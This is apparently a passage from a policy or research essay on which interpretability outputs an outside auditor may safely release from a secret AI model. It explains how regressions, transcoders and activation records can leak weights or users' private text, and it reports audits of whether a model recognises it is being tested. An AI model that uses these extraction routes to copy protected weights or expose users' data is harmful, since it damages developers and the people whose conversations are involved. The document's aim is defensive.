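where *u* is a row of 4,096 weights and *c* is a constant, often zero. A linear regression of *t* on *h* returns *w* = *u* and *b* = *c*, apart from rounding. If the auditor uses 4,107 tokens from separate transcripts, the regression has ten residual degrees of freedom and isn't saturated, so it passes both checks for a safe statistic. Repeating it for all 16,384 neurons gives the auditor the whole matrix of 67.1 million weights.

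Here, a regression that fails the degrees-of-freedom rule can reveal less about *u* than one that passes. With only 400 tokens, the regression fails, but it can determine *u* in at most about a tenth of the directions. To pass, it needs enough examples to determine *u* in all of them.

Ritchie relies on suspicious code to reveal this kind of manipulation. That safeguard is weaker in interpretability research, where researchers routinely predict one part of a model from another. An auditor might innocently look for the direction that makes the model answer "yes" rather than "no" by regressing the difference between those two logits on the final activation. The regression coefficients are exactly the difference between two rows of *U*.

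The checker therefore has to see the target variable and the code that produced it, as well as the coefficients. Two tests could help, though neither is established practice. The first is to measure how well the regression predicts examples not used to fit it. A regression on human-assigned labels will make errors, while a regression on a neuron's input will be right to the last few decimal places. The second is for the developer to compare the released vector with the rows and columns of the model's weight matrices. Two unrelated directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.016 in size, so a value of 0.9 would be a clear warning. The checker still needs the code because an auditor could defeat this comparison by releasing mixtures of several neurons' weights and separating them later.

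### Accuracy figures

A probe's accuracy is an ordinary statistic. If a probe labels 368 of 400 transcripts correctly, its accuracy is 92%. This is one of only 401 possible results, so it carries less than nine bits of information. That is too little to contain a row of weights, even if the probe itself contains one.

The usual rules for counts then apply unchanged. If the auditor reports 368 correct out of 400 and later 368 out of 399, a reader can tell that the probe got the missing transcript wrong. A developer unwilling to release the probe can keep it in the protected environment, let later auditors run it on new transcripts, and release only the counts.

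## Extracted features, their example texts and their labels

A probe can only detect a property that somebody has already labelled. An auditor who doesn't know what to look for can instead train a sparse autoencoder and interpret its features. This produces four outputs that the auditor might want to release, and each discloses something different.

### Training a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder has an encoder and a decoder. For an activation *x*, the encoder calculates how active each feature is:

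*f*ᵢ = ReLU(*e*ᵢ·*x* + *c*ᵢ).

The decoder multiplies each feature's direction, *d*ᵢ, by its activity and adds up the results to rebuild the activation:

*x̂* = *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …

Training adjusts all of these numbers to make the following as small as possible on average:

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ*(*f*₁‖*d*₁‖ + *f*₂‖*d*₂‖ + …).

The first part of the loss is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on activity, which pushes the network to use few features at a time. Suppose *x* is (3, 1). The directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) can rebuild it with activities of 3 and 1, for a penalty of 4*λ*. A single direction of length 1 that points at (3, 1) needs an activity of 3.16, for a penalty of 3.16*λ*. If such activations are common, the network has a lower loss when it uses a separate direction for them.

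Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied this method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. They trained autoencoders with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on activations from the middle of the model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on each token, and together they explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

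An auditor who does the same gets a dictionary (all the directions, usually with the encoder), activation records (which features were active on which tokens, and how strongly), the passages on which each feature was most active, and a label for each feature.

### The dictionary

With activations 4,096 numbers long and 65,536 features, the decoder's directions contain 268 million numbers, and the encoder contains the same number. The decoder is four times the size of the 67.1-million-weight matrix in the earlier example, but most of its directions probably don't match particular weights. Templeton and colleagues compared a random sample of features from their smallest dictionary with every neuron in the preceding layers. For 82% of the features, even the best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less. This evidence is indirect because they compared when features and neurons were active,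 not the weights.

The dictionary discloses the model's width and the directions in which its activations usually vary. It can also disclose what the developer's training data contains. Templeton and colleagues found that common chemical elements almost always had their own features and rare ones did not. In a dictionary with *N* working features, a concept had an even chance of having its own feature if it made up slightly less than one in *N* tokens. They trained their largest dictionary, which had about 12 million working features, on a mixture of text very similar to Sonnet's training data. A feature for an obscure chemical would therefore suggest that Sonnet's data mentioned the chemical at least once every 12 million tokens or so. A competitor could use many such estimates to imitate the developer's data mixture. Training the dictionary on public text should reduce this risk, although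 the researchers couldn't tell whether a concept's frequency in the model's own training data also matters.

A dictionary can even contain something close to an individual record. If a feature is active on only one training example, the reconstruction error is smallest when

*f*ᵢ*d*ᵢ = *x* − *b* − (the contributions of the other features).

The feature's direction is then whatever was distinctive about that one activation. A checker could remove every feature active in fewer than ten documents, by analogy with the threshold rule. This is a proposal, not an established practice.

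### Activation records

An activation record is a compressed activation. Anyone who also has the dictionary can add up the listed directions to get an approximate copy of the original vector, and then try to recover the text from it.

Releasing only the list of active features, without their strengths, does little to limit disclosure. A list of 300 features chosen from 65,536 can hold about 2,750 bits, while choosing the next token takes about 17. *A Privacy Study of Sparse Collaborative Inference* (2026) tested the same idea on images by keeping 5% of the numbers in each activation and measuring how closely an attacker could rebuild the picture, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The attacker scored 0.435 with the positions and values of those numbers and 0.428 with the positions alone, compared with 0.559 with the full activation and 0.142 with random positions.

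A checker should therefore treat activation records from users' conversations as individual records, like raw activations. Counts are much safer. For example, an auditor could report that a feature was active in 130 of 200 test transcripts and 12 of 200 ordinary ones, and the checker would apply the usual rules for tables.

### A transcoder as a copy of a layer

A transcoder has the same structure as a sparse autoencoder but a different target. It receives the input to a feed-forward block and learns to reproduce the block's output, *y*, by minimising ‖*y* − *ŷ*‖², where *ŷ* is the transcoder's output, while keeping few features active. Releasing a transcoder therefore means releasing an approximate copy of part of the model. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) also describes a version that multiplies the input by an extra matrix to capture the linear part of what the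 block does.

The copy can include approximate weights. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, examined 13 public transcoders for open models with 1 to 27 billion weights. Many features had nearly the same input and output directions as a single neuron in the original block. They also trained transcoders of different sizes on one layer of Gemma 3 4B. With 32,000 features, 78% of the layer's neurons had a matching feature, and with 256,000, 93% did. They counted a match when the cosine similarity was at least 0.7. At exactly 0.7, only about half of the feature's squared length lies along the neuron's direction, so these are rough copies.

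Each neuron in these models multiplies two weighted sums of the input. If *u* and *g* are the two rows of weights, a strongly active neuron responds mainly to *u* + *g* or to *u* − *g*, depending on the sign of its output. Matched neurons typically had two features, one for each sign. Someone who had both features and worked out the right scale for each could add and subtract them to estimate *u* and *g* separately.

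A recipient with one transcoder doesn't know which features match neurons, but a second transcoder for the same layer would help identify them. When Shabalin and Piotrowski trained two 32,000-feature transcoders from different random starting points, about 9,800 features appeared in both, and 7,600 of those matched a neuron. The other features varied more between runs. A checker should therefore consider all the transcoders for a layer together, even if each looked acceptable on its own.

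The problem may be worse for larger models. Google's transcoders for Gemma 3 all had about 262,000 features. In a late layer, the share of features that matched a neuron rose from 5.9% for the smallest model studied to 37.1% for the largest. Matches were rare in early layers. Nobody knows whether the trend continues in the much larger models that developers keep secret.

Transcoders also seem to disclose more about weights than autoencoders. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) compared the two on a model built with known output directions for its neurons. The transcoder's directions were on average 52.6% closer to the known ones, measured by cosine similarity.

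### How faithful the copies are

A replacement model uses transcoders in place of all the original model's feed-forward blocks but keeps its attention layers. In *Circuit Tracing*, Anthropic's researchers tested one for an 18-layer research model. It chose the same next token as the original for 50% of a varied set of prompts. To exclude easy cases, they used only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence.

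Later results vary widely. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* reports 59% token accuracy, and the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) still gives about 50%. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for the smallest of four Qwen-3 models, but the test prompts came from one memory-management task with a fixed output format, which makes many next tokens easy to predict.

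Replacing a single block increases prediction error much less. In *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025), transcoders for individual layers of Gemma 2 2B explained 67% to 82% of the variance in the block's output, and replacing a block with one raised the model's prediction error by 0.5%.

Making such copies of small models takes relatively little computing power. *CLT-Forge* (2026) describes training a transcoder with 65,536 features per layer for Llama-3.2-1B in 17 hours on one machine with eight graphics processors.

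### Using fidelity to measure disclosure

The checker could use the fidelity of a replacement model to measure how much a transcoder discloses. This proposal is based on an analogy with the simulated attacks that data facilities run on trained models, and is not an established practice.

The checker would first have to decide what input each transcoder receives. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) distinguishes three tests. The first replaces a single block with its transcoder and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. The second replaces every block but gives each transcoder the input that the original model would have computed. The third replaces every block and lets errors from earlier layers affect later ones. The first test shows how much each transcoder discloses about its own layer, and only the third shows how well a thief's model would run.

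The checker should also try to repair the copy before testing it, because a thief would. Shabalin and Piotrowski show that a small repair can help a lot. Keeping only the most active neurons in each block gave them a poor replacement model, but after they trained a single matrix to correct each block's output, its predictions were closer to the original's than those of models built from transcoders.

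Finally, the result needs a baseline. If the repaired copy agrees with the original on a share *a* of next tokens, and the recipient could have reached *b* without the release, the score could be

(*a* − *b*)/(1 − *b*).

Suppose a model agrees with the original 95% of the time when a transcoder replaces one block, and 90% of the time when that block is removed. The baseline *b* is then 0.90 and the score is (0.95 − 0.90)/(1 − 0.90), or 0.5, meaning the transcoder recovers half of the agreement lost by removing the block. If the recipient has an open model that the developer lightly revised to make the original, *b* should be the open model's agreement with the original.

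A high score doesn't mean the recipient can run the model. In a basic layer 4,096 numbers wide, the attention part has about 67 million weights and the feed-forward block has 134 million, so even a perfect set of transcoders would leave out the attention weights, a third of each layer. The missing weights protect the model less if a similar open model can supply them.

A low fidelity score doesn't prove that a transcoder is safe. It may still contain approximate copies of individual neurons' weights, so the checker should also compare its directions with the model's weights. Fidelity also doesn't show whether the copy works in the same way as the original. The LessWrong post *cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful* describes a toy model in which a transcoder matched the original's behaviour but replaced a calculation of several steps with a sum of single-step ones. This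 difference matters to a researcher who wants to explain the model, but it matters little to a thief who wants a working copy.

Error terms in an attribution graph can also be disclosive. A transcoder's output plus its error term is the block's exact output, so a recipient given the error terms, the transcoder and its inputs would have exact input-output pairs for the block and could use them to solve for its weights.

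### The passages that activate a feature most

Researchers usually interpret a feature by reading the passages that activate it most. Templeton and colleagues chose the examples in their paper from each feature's top 20 passages. These passages are maxima, a type of output that statistical agencies class as unsafe and normally withhold. A top passage discloses more than a maximum wage does, because it reproduces a stretch of someone's text word for word instead of giving one number about one person.

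Requiring a feature to be active in a minimum number of documents doesn't solve this, because the passage at the top of the list comes from a single document even if the feature is active in 10,000. Rounding the feature's activity doesn't help either, because the passage itself is what needs protecting.

The auditor can avoid the problem by looking for examples in different text. Templeton and colleagues took theirs from The Pile and Common Crawl, two public research datasets, rather than from Anthropic's training data. Even if Anthropic trained on some of the same web pages, the published examples don't show which ones. Similarly, to study how Gemma 3 behaves as a chatbot, McDougall and colleagues took users' prompts from two public collections and had Gemma write the replies.

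But public text may not show what a feature does. Templeton and colleagues warn that their examples include none of the conversations used to fine-tune Claude, so features related to those conversations may be unclear. An auditor investigating whether a model recognises tests would often have this problem, but the auditor could search its own 400 transcripts for examples. If the only clear examples are private, someone can write new passages, check that they activate the feature, and release those instead.

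### A feature about one private person

The threshold rule fits the feature better than the passages. A checker could require at least ten distinct source documents before releasing anything about a feature, counting copies of a document, or several conversations with the same user, as one. Using the rule this way is another analogy, and it fails for features about individual people.

Templeton and colleagues found features for Margaret Thatcher, Abraham Lincoln, Albert Einstein and other famous people. A private person is unlikely to have a feature in a dictionary trained on general web text. If a concept needs one mention per 12 million tokens to get a feature, a person would need more than 800,000 mentions in a training set of 10 trillion tokens.

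A name can get its own feature with far fewer mentions if the auditor trains the autoencoder on a small private collection. With 65,536 features and 40 million tokens of users' conversations, one mention per 65,536 tokens is about 610 mentions. If a parent discusses a custody dispute in three very long conversations and names the child 750 times, the child might get a feature. The threshold would block that feature because it rests on only three documents.

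Suppose 40 members of staff at a school each ask the model for advice about the same pupil, naming the pupil 20 times. The resulting feature has 40 source documents and passes easily. But its existence shows that many people discussed this pupil with the model, and a label such as "aggressive behaviour by [pupil's name]" would disclose far more. This is class disclosure, because the secret is what all the documents have in common, and more documents would make it clearer.

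Counting the people a feature describes would work better than counting documents. The pupil's feature describes one person, so it would fail a threshold of ten. Einstein's would fail too, even though text about him is unsurprising in a language model's training data. The checker would need an exception for public figures, and deciding who is a public figure takes judgement.

Removing the label wouldn't be enough if the auditor also released the dictionary. Templeton and colleagues looked for particular concepts by giving the model phrases such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and noting the five most active features on the last token. Anyone with the dictionary and access to the model's activations could do the same with a list of pupils' names. The checker would also have to delete the feature's directions from the dictionary, and could run the same search to look for similar features.

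Deleting one feature may not remove all the information about something, since several broader features can together identify it. Templeton and colleagues point out that features for large non-capital cities and for places in New York State would be enough to specify New York City. For the same reason, a model may contain information about a subject even when the dictionary has no feature for it. Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but only about 60% of them had features in the largest dictionary.

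### Labels

A label is free text, so a checker has no number to test. Claude wrote most of the labels in Templeton and colleagues' list of safety-related features, and most are too general to expose anyone, such as one about mentions of smallpox. But whoever writes a label works from example passages and may copy from them. One label in the list mentions AI systems answering follow-up questions, admitting mistakes, challenging premises and rejecting inappropriate requests. OpenAI's 2022 announcement of ChatGPT listed the same four abilities in the same order. That text was public, but a label based on a confidential document could repeat the document's wording in the same way.

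The simplest precaution is to write labels only from passages that are already safe to release. A person should still read the labels. Reading ten-word labels for 65,536 features at 250 words a minute would take about 44 hours, which is tedious but possible. Software could search for names and numbers first, but it would probably miss a description that identifies someone without naming them.

### Descriptions of individual activations

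A newer method describes a single activation in ordinary language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two language models together. The first turns an activation *h* into a written description, and the second produces an approximation of *h* from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for minimizing the difference between *h* and the approximation. The trained pairs recovered 60% to 80% of the variance in the original activations.

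A human reader can also learn anything that a description must preserve to rebuild the activation. The descriptions revealed traits of users, such as gender or occupation, that the model could infer from the conversation. Some contained guesses about things the user had not stated, and such guesses can harm a person as much when they are false as when they are true. For example, when an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, the descriptions suggested the model had inferred that the user's first language was Russian.

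The descriptions tend to convey a text's subject better than its exact wording. For a rhyme about a man grabbing a carrot, they mentioned the carrot, the planned rhyme "rabbit" and the tone of a children's verse, but they also included invented lines. When another text mentioned a royal dynasty, the description falsely named one of its kings. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that a claim was more likely to be true if it appeared in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens. Readers could therefore separate much of the truth from the invention more reliably with descriptions for a whole conversation than with a single one.

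Inspecting a model's internals may also expose confidential instructions. The paper cites earlier work in which researchers used texts with known contents, including system prompts, to train systems to answer questions about activations. It also shows that descriptions can lead to secrets about training. The Russian replies led Anthropic to find faulty training examples in which the prompts had been translated into English but the responses had not. Anthropic chose to publish this, but an outside auditor might find something similar that the developer wants to keep private.

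*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that, on some tasks, descriptions of activations added nothing to what another model could infer from the input text. This makes them less useful to an auditor who wants to understand the model's internal processing, but releasing a description that mostly restates the input still discloses a user's message in different words.

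It isn't practical for a checker to read every description. With one 100-word description for each of the 400,000 tokens in the earlier example, there would be 40 million words, which would take about 2,700 hours to read. The auditor could instead sort the descriptions inside the protected environment, for example by whether they mention being tested, and release only the totals. Any descriptions the auditor needs to publish should come from transcripts that the auditor wrote. The checker could also measure how often the method repeats private details by planting invented names and telephone numbers in test conversations and searching the descriptions for them, although this isn't an established practice.

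The two trained models, one that writes descriptions and one that rebuilds activations, need more protection than their outputs. The first starts as a copy of the model being studied, and the second as a copy of that model's earlier layers. If the studied model is secret, releasing the two trained models would disclose a modified version of its weights.

### What developers have published

Developers have published many findings about features in their closed models, but the trained networks they have released are for open ones. At OpenAI, for example, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations for 40 billion tokens, but released autoencoders only for open-source models.

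| Work | Closed model | Published about it | Released for others to use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Templeton and colleagues | Claude 3 Sonnet | Selected features, labels, public example texts and a map of related features | A description of the method |
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-4 | The dictionary's size and amount of training | Code, a visualizer, and autoencoders for open-source models |
| *Circuit Tracing* | Claude 3.5 Haiku | The range of transcoder sizes | Training guidance and code for displaying graphs |
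| Fraser-Taliente and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6 and others | Selected descriptions and test results | Training code and trained networks for open models |

Templeton and colleagues give the clearest reasons for withholding information. Claude 3 Sonnet is proprietary "for both safety and competitive reasons", so they didn't report the model's size, left the units off some plots and used a simplified tokenizer. Their map of related features also discloses less than the similarity scores behind it. A complete table of exact scores would determine the whole dictionary up to a rotation and reveal the model's width, while the two-dimensional map shows only roughly which features are close together.

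McDougall and colleagues released thousands of autoencoders and transcoders for Gemma 3 to help outside researchers study more complex behaviour. Anyone could already download the model, so Google had no secret internals to protect.

According to *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a commentary from May 2026, Anthropic has also applied its description method to real conversations from users who had agreed to let it train on them. The descriptions indicated that Claude suspected a test in under 1% of those conversations, compared with 26% of problems in a coding benchmark. An auditor could ask for the same two percentages without any user's text, or any description of it, leaving the protected environment.

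## Deciding on a release by fixed rules or by trained judgement

A checker can treat a limit, such as ten source documents per feature, as final or as a starting point for discussion. Statistical agencies use both approaches. In rules-based checking, the checker releases every result that meets the rules and no others. In principles-based checking, the same limits are rules of thumb, and either the researcher or the checker can argue that a limit is wrong for a particular result.

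### Exceptions in both directions

Alves and Ritchie, in *Runners, repeaters, strangers and aliens*, compare the two approaches using invented tables about diabetes. One table counts patients by diagnosis and by whether they carry a genetic marker, and only two of the diagnosed men lack the marker. Under a fixed threshold of three, the facility must refuse the table. In a principles-based facility, the researcher can ask for an exception on three conditions:

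- The result isn't disclosive.
- The detail matters to the research.
- The researcher rarely asks for exceptions.

Nobody defines "matters" or "rarely" in advance, so the two sides have to negotiate. The second condition prevents arguments over figures the researcher doesn't need, and the third discourages researchers from treating every result as special.

The checker can also decide that a rule is too weak. Another table divides the 20 diagnosed men by body mass index. None are in the two lowest bands, 3 are in the next and 17 are in the highest. The group is far larger than the threshold of three, but the table reveals that every diagnosed man in the data is overweight or obese. A checker with discretion can block this class disclosure, which the threshold alone would allow.

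Raising a fixed threshold protects people better but blocks more useful results. If researchers can ask for exceptions, the facility can set a stricter threshold, commonly ten, and still release harmless results that fall below it. Alves and Ritchie argue that this makes principles-based checking both safer and more useful.

More elaborate rules don't solve the problem. Alves and Ritchie cite a clear 17-word threshold rule that grew to 47 words as its author tried to cover real cases. The longer version needed a specialist to interpret it, and a determined researcher could easily challenge it.

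Alves and Ritchie say that almost all rules-based organisations have some informal way for researchers to get around the rules. They consider this a poor compromise, because researchers can't predict the outcome and every checker needs the skill to handle unofficial exceptions. Checkers still lack the authority to block a disclosive result that meets the rules.

### Cost, consistency and training

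Principles-based checking has some drawbacks. Checkers need statistical skills to negotiate, two checkers may reach different decisions on the same output, and researchers need training before they can make a sensible case.

Most of the evidence on these points comes from the UK's Office for National Statistics, where the approach began. In 2010, its research facility handled about 2,000 requests, each containing anything from a single regression to dozens of linked tables. Five checkers each took one day a week and reported spending two to three hours of it checking, which adds up to less than one full-time job.

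The only peer-reviewed paper to compare the two approaches directly, which Ritchie co-wrote, also examines consistency. The facility employed about twenty checkers over seven years, and periodic reviews found slight differences in judgement but no practical difference in outcomes. Researchers had noticed that one checker was more lenient than the others, but that checker's approvals were still well within the safety margin. However, when one facility failed to train its new staff, its checking immediately became slower and less accurate.

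This evidence is encouraging, but it comes largely from people who designed or ran the system. It also shows only that checkers agreed with one another, not that they caught every disclosive result.

Fixed rules can be very cheap to run if a facility restricts what researchers can do. At Norway's microdata.no, a computer makes every decision, so researchers see the outcome immediately, but they must accept strict limits, including an initial minimum of 1,000 observations for tables. LISSY, a service for analysing income and wealth data, also applies simple rules automatically but can refer doubtful jobs to a person. It handled 73,000 jobs in 2018 with a small staff. Alves and Ritchie conclude that any of these systems can be efficient, and that there is no solid evidence that principles-based checking is more expensive.

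### Sorting requests by familiarity

Alves and Ritchie explain the low cost of the British system with a model from manufacturing that sorts orders by how familiar they are. When applied to output checking, the model sorts requests into four types.

| Type | Approximate share | Example | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runner | 80–90% | A simple table with large counts, or regression coefficients | A quick check against the rules |
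| Repeater | 10–20% | A table with a count below the threshold, or a graph with outliers | Someone who knows the data and can judge the context |
| Stranger | 1–2% | A type of statistic with no guidelines yet | An expert who can assess it and write new guidelines |
| Alien | Not estimated | Individual records, quotations or video | A decision about whether the facility should release such things at all |

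Ideally, each kind of stranger appears only once, because the expert who decides whether to release it also decides whether staff should treat similar results as runners or repeaters in future. Researchers learn that runners are released faster, which encourages them to submit results that are easy to check.

In an AI audit, most requests would at first be for unfamiliar kinds of output, because nobody has agreed guidelines for releasing probe vectors, heat maps or transcoders. Scarce experts would therefore have to do much of the checking, and their workload would fall only after they had written guidelines. Staff time is already the main constraint on simpler evaluations. Trask and colleagues found that negotiating legal agreements and reviewing code had replaced computing power as the bottleneck in double-blind testing.

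### Who has to prove what

In the SACRO guide, Ritchie describes two ways to proceed when nobody can say for certain whether a result is disclosive. A default-closed checker refuses the result until someone shows that it carries no meaningful risk, while a default-open checker releases it unless someone shows that the risk is meaningful.

The two approaches should lead to the same decisions if everyone knows all the risks. In practice, nobody can prove that a result is safe against every possible attack. If the researcher explains why one attack would fail, a default-closed checker can always ask about another. Ritchie calls this the "what if..?" approach and associates it with people who would rather not commit themselves.

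The default-open checker uses what Ritchie calls "chain-of-events" reasoning. The checker assumes the result is safe, then looks for a specific series of events that would lead to a breach and considers how plausible each event is.

Ritchie applies this to a graph of hourly wages by age, in which one 45-year-old earns far more than the others. A reader might identify this person if all the data came from one company and everyone knew who its highest earner was. The checker can easily find out whether this is so. A reader might also identify the person if the paper mentioned that all the highest earners are lawyers in West London, or if the person had told a friend about taking part in the survey, but Ritchie considers both unlikely. The person could recognise their own wage, but would learn nothing new.

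The graph also shows the highest wage at each age. Maxima are normally unsafe to release, but these show only that nobody in the sample earned a millionaire's wage and that some people of each age were well paid, so Ritchie would release the graph. A default-closed checker might keep asking for reassurance about a 19-year-old earning about £70 an hour in 2002, who could be a footballer or an actor.

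A harmless result can still look disclosive. Ritchie imagines a street survey in Cardiff in which only one respondent who doesn't speak Welsh supports independence. Someone might announce that they know who it is, and the survey's owner would have to deal with the resulting complaint even if the guess was wrong. The checker can weigh this risk to the facility's reputation.

### When a leak can't be undone

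Ritchie favours the default-open approach partly because research results carry little risk to begin with. Releasing a model's internals may not be low-risk.

Let *p* be the probability that a release leads to a breach, *L* the harm from the breach and *B* the benefit of the release. The release is worthwhile if

*pL* < *B*.

If the harm would be 100 times the benefit, a release is justified only if the probability of harm is below 1%. A checker who knows the data and can't think of a plausible attack might reasonably be that confident. If the harm would be a million times the benefit, as it might be if the release helped someone steal a leading model, the probability must be below one in a million, and failing to think of an attack doesn't justify that much confidence.

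A checker using chain-of-events reasoning would have approved the release of shuffled activations until Thomas and colleagues defeated the shuffling. A checker can reverse a refusal later, but can't recall a file that has already been released.

Refusing every release is also risky, because a dangerous model may then go unexamined. Hurel and colleagues recommend that security concerns not impede safety-critical evaluation. A developer that refuses by default could block an audit indefinitely by thinking of new attacks.

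For weights, a checker can sometimes decide on a release by measuring how much information the result could hold. A probe's accuracy figure is too small to hold a row of weights, so the checker doesn't have to consider attacks one by one. A sensible policy, though not an established one, would be to withhold larger results by default and release those too small to hold a meaningful share of the weights, as long as the checker adds up releases over time.

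The size of a result is a much worse guide to privacy risk, because a single bit can disclose whether someone has a disease. The checker can still reason through the chain of events by asking who might know that a particular user's conversation was in the sample and what they would learn from the result.

Principles-based checking also assumes that people make requests in good faith. Its supporters wrote in 2015 that they knew of no academic researcher who had maliciously breached confidentiality rules. That record is less reassuring for AI models, which are worth far more to a thief than most survey data. A dishonest auditor could make a persuasive case for an exception, and a result isn't safer to release because it is important. Even an honest auditor's laptop might be poorly protected. The Office for National Statistics fully checked even the intermediate results that researchers took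 away to work on, because it assumed that anything that left could become public, which did happen, though rarely.

An audit could therefore combine the two approaches. Fixed rules would always block the most dangerous results, such as enough activations to solve for a weight matrix. They would also guarantee the release of certain small results, so that a developer with an interest in the findings couldn't use its discretion to suppress them. Trained checkers would decide the rest. They could tighten a limit themselves but would need a second reviewer to loosen one.

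### What the proposals for AI audits specify

Existing proposals describe the mechanisms for controlling releases in more detail than the criteria for approving them. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a paper for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, combines three components. Secure hardware protects the model while it runs. A standard "Evaluation Instrumentation Interface" gives the evaluator analytical signals without revealing the raw parameters. A "governed egress pipeline" controls what leaves and limits how much an evaluator could extract.

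The paper also analyses the remaining risks and describes three ways to set up the system, which differ in how the parties must trust one another. It describes the secure hardware as ready for use, but the instrumentation layer is a design that still needs to be built and tested. The abstract states that the pipeline bounds the risk of extraction, but it doesn't give the bound.

Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, has tested part of a similar design. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes the work of Alejandro Tlaie Boria, who used a secure enclave from Tinfoil, McCann-Sayles and Verma's company. The design lets an auditor record activations, steer the model, compute input gradients and see which specialised parts of the model process each token. Other controls restrict and monitor what the auditor exports.

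In a test on GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion weights, running in the enclave with the activation-recording tools attached added 33% to 38% to the processing time. Most of the added time came from a slower mode that the model has to run in while the tools are attached, and better software could reduce it. The test shows that recording activations in an enclave is practical. McCann-Sayles and Verma write that the auditor leaves with only the results of an agreed computation, but they don't give a rule for deciding which results are safe. Agreeing on the computation isn't enough, since the same program can average 200 transcripts or return a single one.

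*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes that evaluators work inside the developer's offices with access similar to an employee's. It suggests company-managed devices, restrictions on copies taken off the premises, and rules for storing, reviewing or deleting the evaluator's notes. These measures reduce how much material has to leave the offices, but they don't include a test for whether a particular probe or activation file is safe to take away.

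They are more specific about published findings. The developer would have a narrowly defined right to redact sensitive information, and the evaluator would keep editorial control and state whether any redaction was material to the conclusions. A developer could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a gap between the secure auditing infrastructure that is possible and what organisations have implemented. Release criteria are part of that gap. A developer could install every component in these proposals and still not know whether to approve the release of a probe vector.

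### What Anthropic withheld from METR's report

Anthropic made such decisions during a recent assessment by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. METR examined how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic and had extensive access to non-public data. Under the terms set out in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on what was missing.

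METR could share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to METR, Anthropic's stated aim was to withhold confidential details that might help rival developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It added that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove.

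Readers could therefore see METR's conclusions and roughly what kind of evidence was missing, but they couldn't check how METR reached those conclusions from the evidence. METR also reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so an expert reader might have interpreted it differently if they had been able to see it.

Readers could still compare the conclusions with public information. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) summarised METR's central estimate as progress at about twice the earlier rate, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. He found the estimate consistent with statements from Anthropic and OpenAI and with the progress outsiders could see. That makes it more believable, but part of the support comes from statements by the company under assessment.

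Redactions don't always remove this much. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where the report noted otherwise. For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published alongside the November assessment, METR worked from a private version of Anthropic's report and described every redaction important to its conclusions. Because METR discloses this each time, readers can tell how much they have to take on trust. Statistical agencies do something similar when they mark a cell as suppressed instead of deleting the whole row.

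Anthropic's reason for the redactions also differs from the concerns behind most output checking. The information could help a competitor, even though it might not identify anyone or contain any weights. Suppose an auditor learns that adding one type of training data halves the cost of teaching a model to write code. That finding may rest on thousands of experiments, so it would pass a minimum count, and it fits in a sentence, so it would pass a limit on volume. Its value depends on what competitors already know, which counts can't measure.

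Judging this kind of risk takes expert knowledge, and the people best placed to do it often work for the developer. Chain-of-events reasoning could make their judgement easier to challenge, because the developer would have to explain, at least to an independent reviewer, what a competitor could do with the information that it couldn't do already. A general claim of confidentiality would not be enough. This is also a proposal by analogy, not an established practice.

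### Working through one request

The following example illustrates how a checker might combine these approaches. The scheme and its limits are an illustration, not an established practice.

An auditor has studied whether a secret model recognises tests. The auditor used 400 transcripts it wrote itself and 56 real conversations that the developer supplied inside the protected environment. The model's activations are 4,096 numbers long, and the developer has not published this width or the number of layers. The auditor asks to release six items, and the checker assumes that anything released could become public.

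| Item | Class | Main test | Decision | Less disclosive substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table of probe accuracies | Runner | Counts, and what the layout reveals | Release after changes | Fewer layers and merged topics |
| Probe vector | Stranger | What the probe predicts, and its similarity to the model's weights | Keep inside | Let later auditors run the probe inside |
| Both sides of a layer for 5,000 tokens | Alien | Number of equations | Refuse, with no exceptions | Probe accuracy before and after the layer |
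| Heat map of a user's message | Stranger | Whose text it is, and how precise the scores are | Refuse | A five-shade map of a similar message that the auditor writes |
| Feature page with 20 example texts | Alien | Source of each text | Release in part | Public or newly written examples |
| Steering result | Runner | Counts, and value to competitors | Release | Already only two counts |

The table gives the probe's accuracy on the 400 transcripts at every layer, so anyone could count the rows to find the number of layers. The auditor can instead report accuracy for one early, one middle and one late layer. The table also shows that the probe was right about 24 of 30 users' conversations on health, 17 of 22 on money and 3 of 4 on legal problems. The legal group has four users, which is below a threshold of ten.

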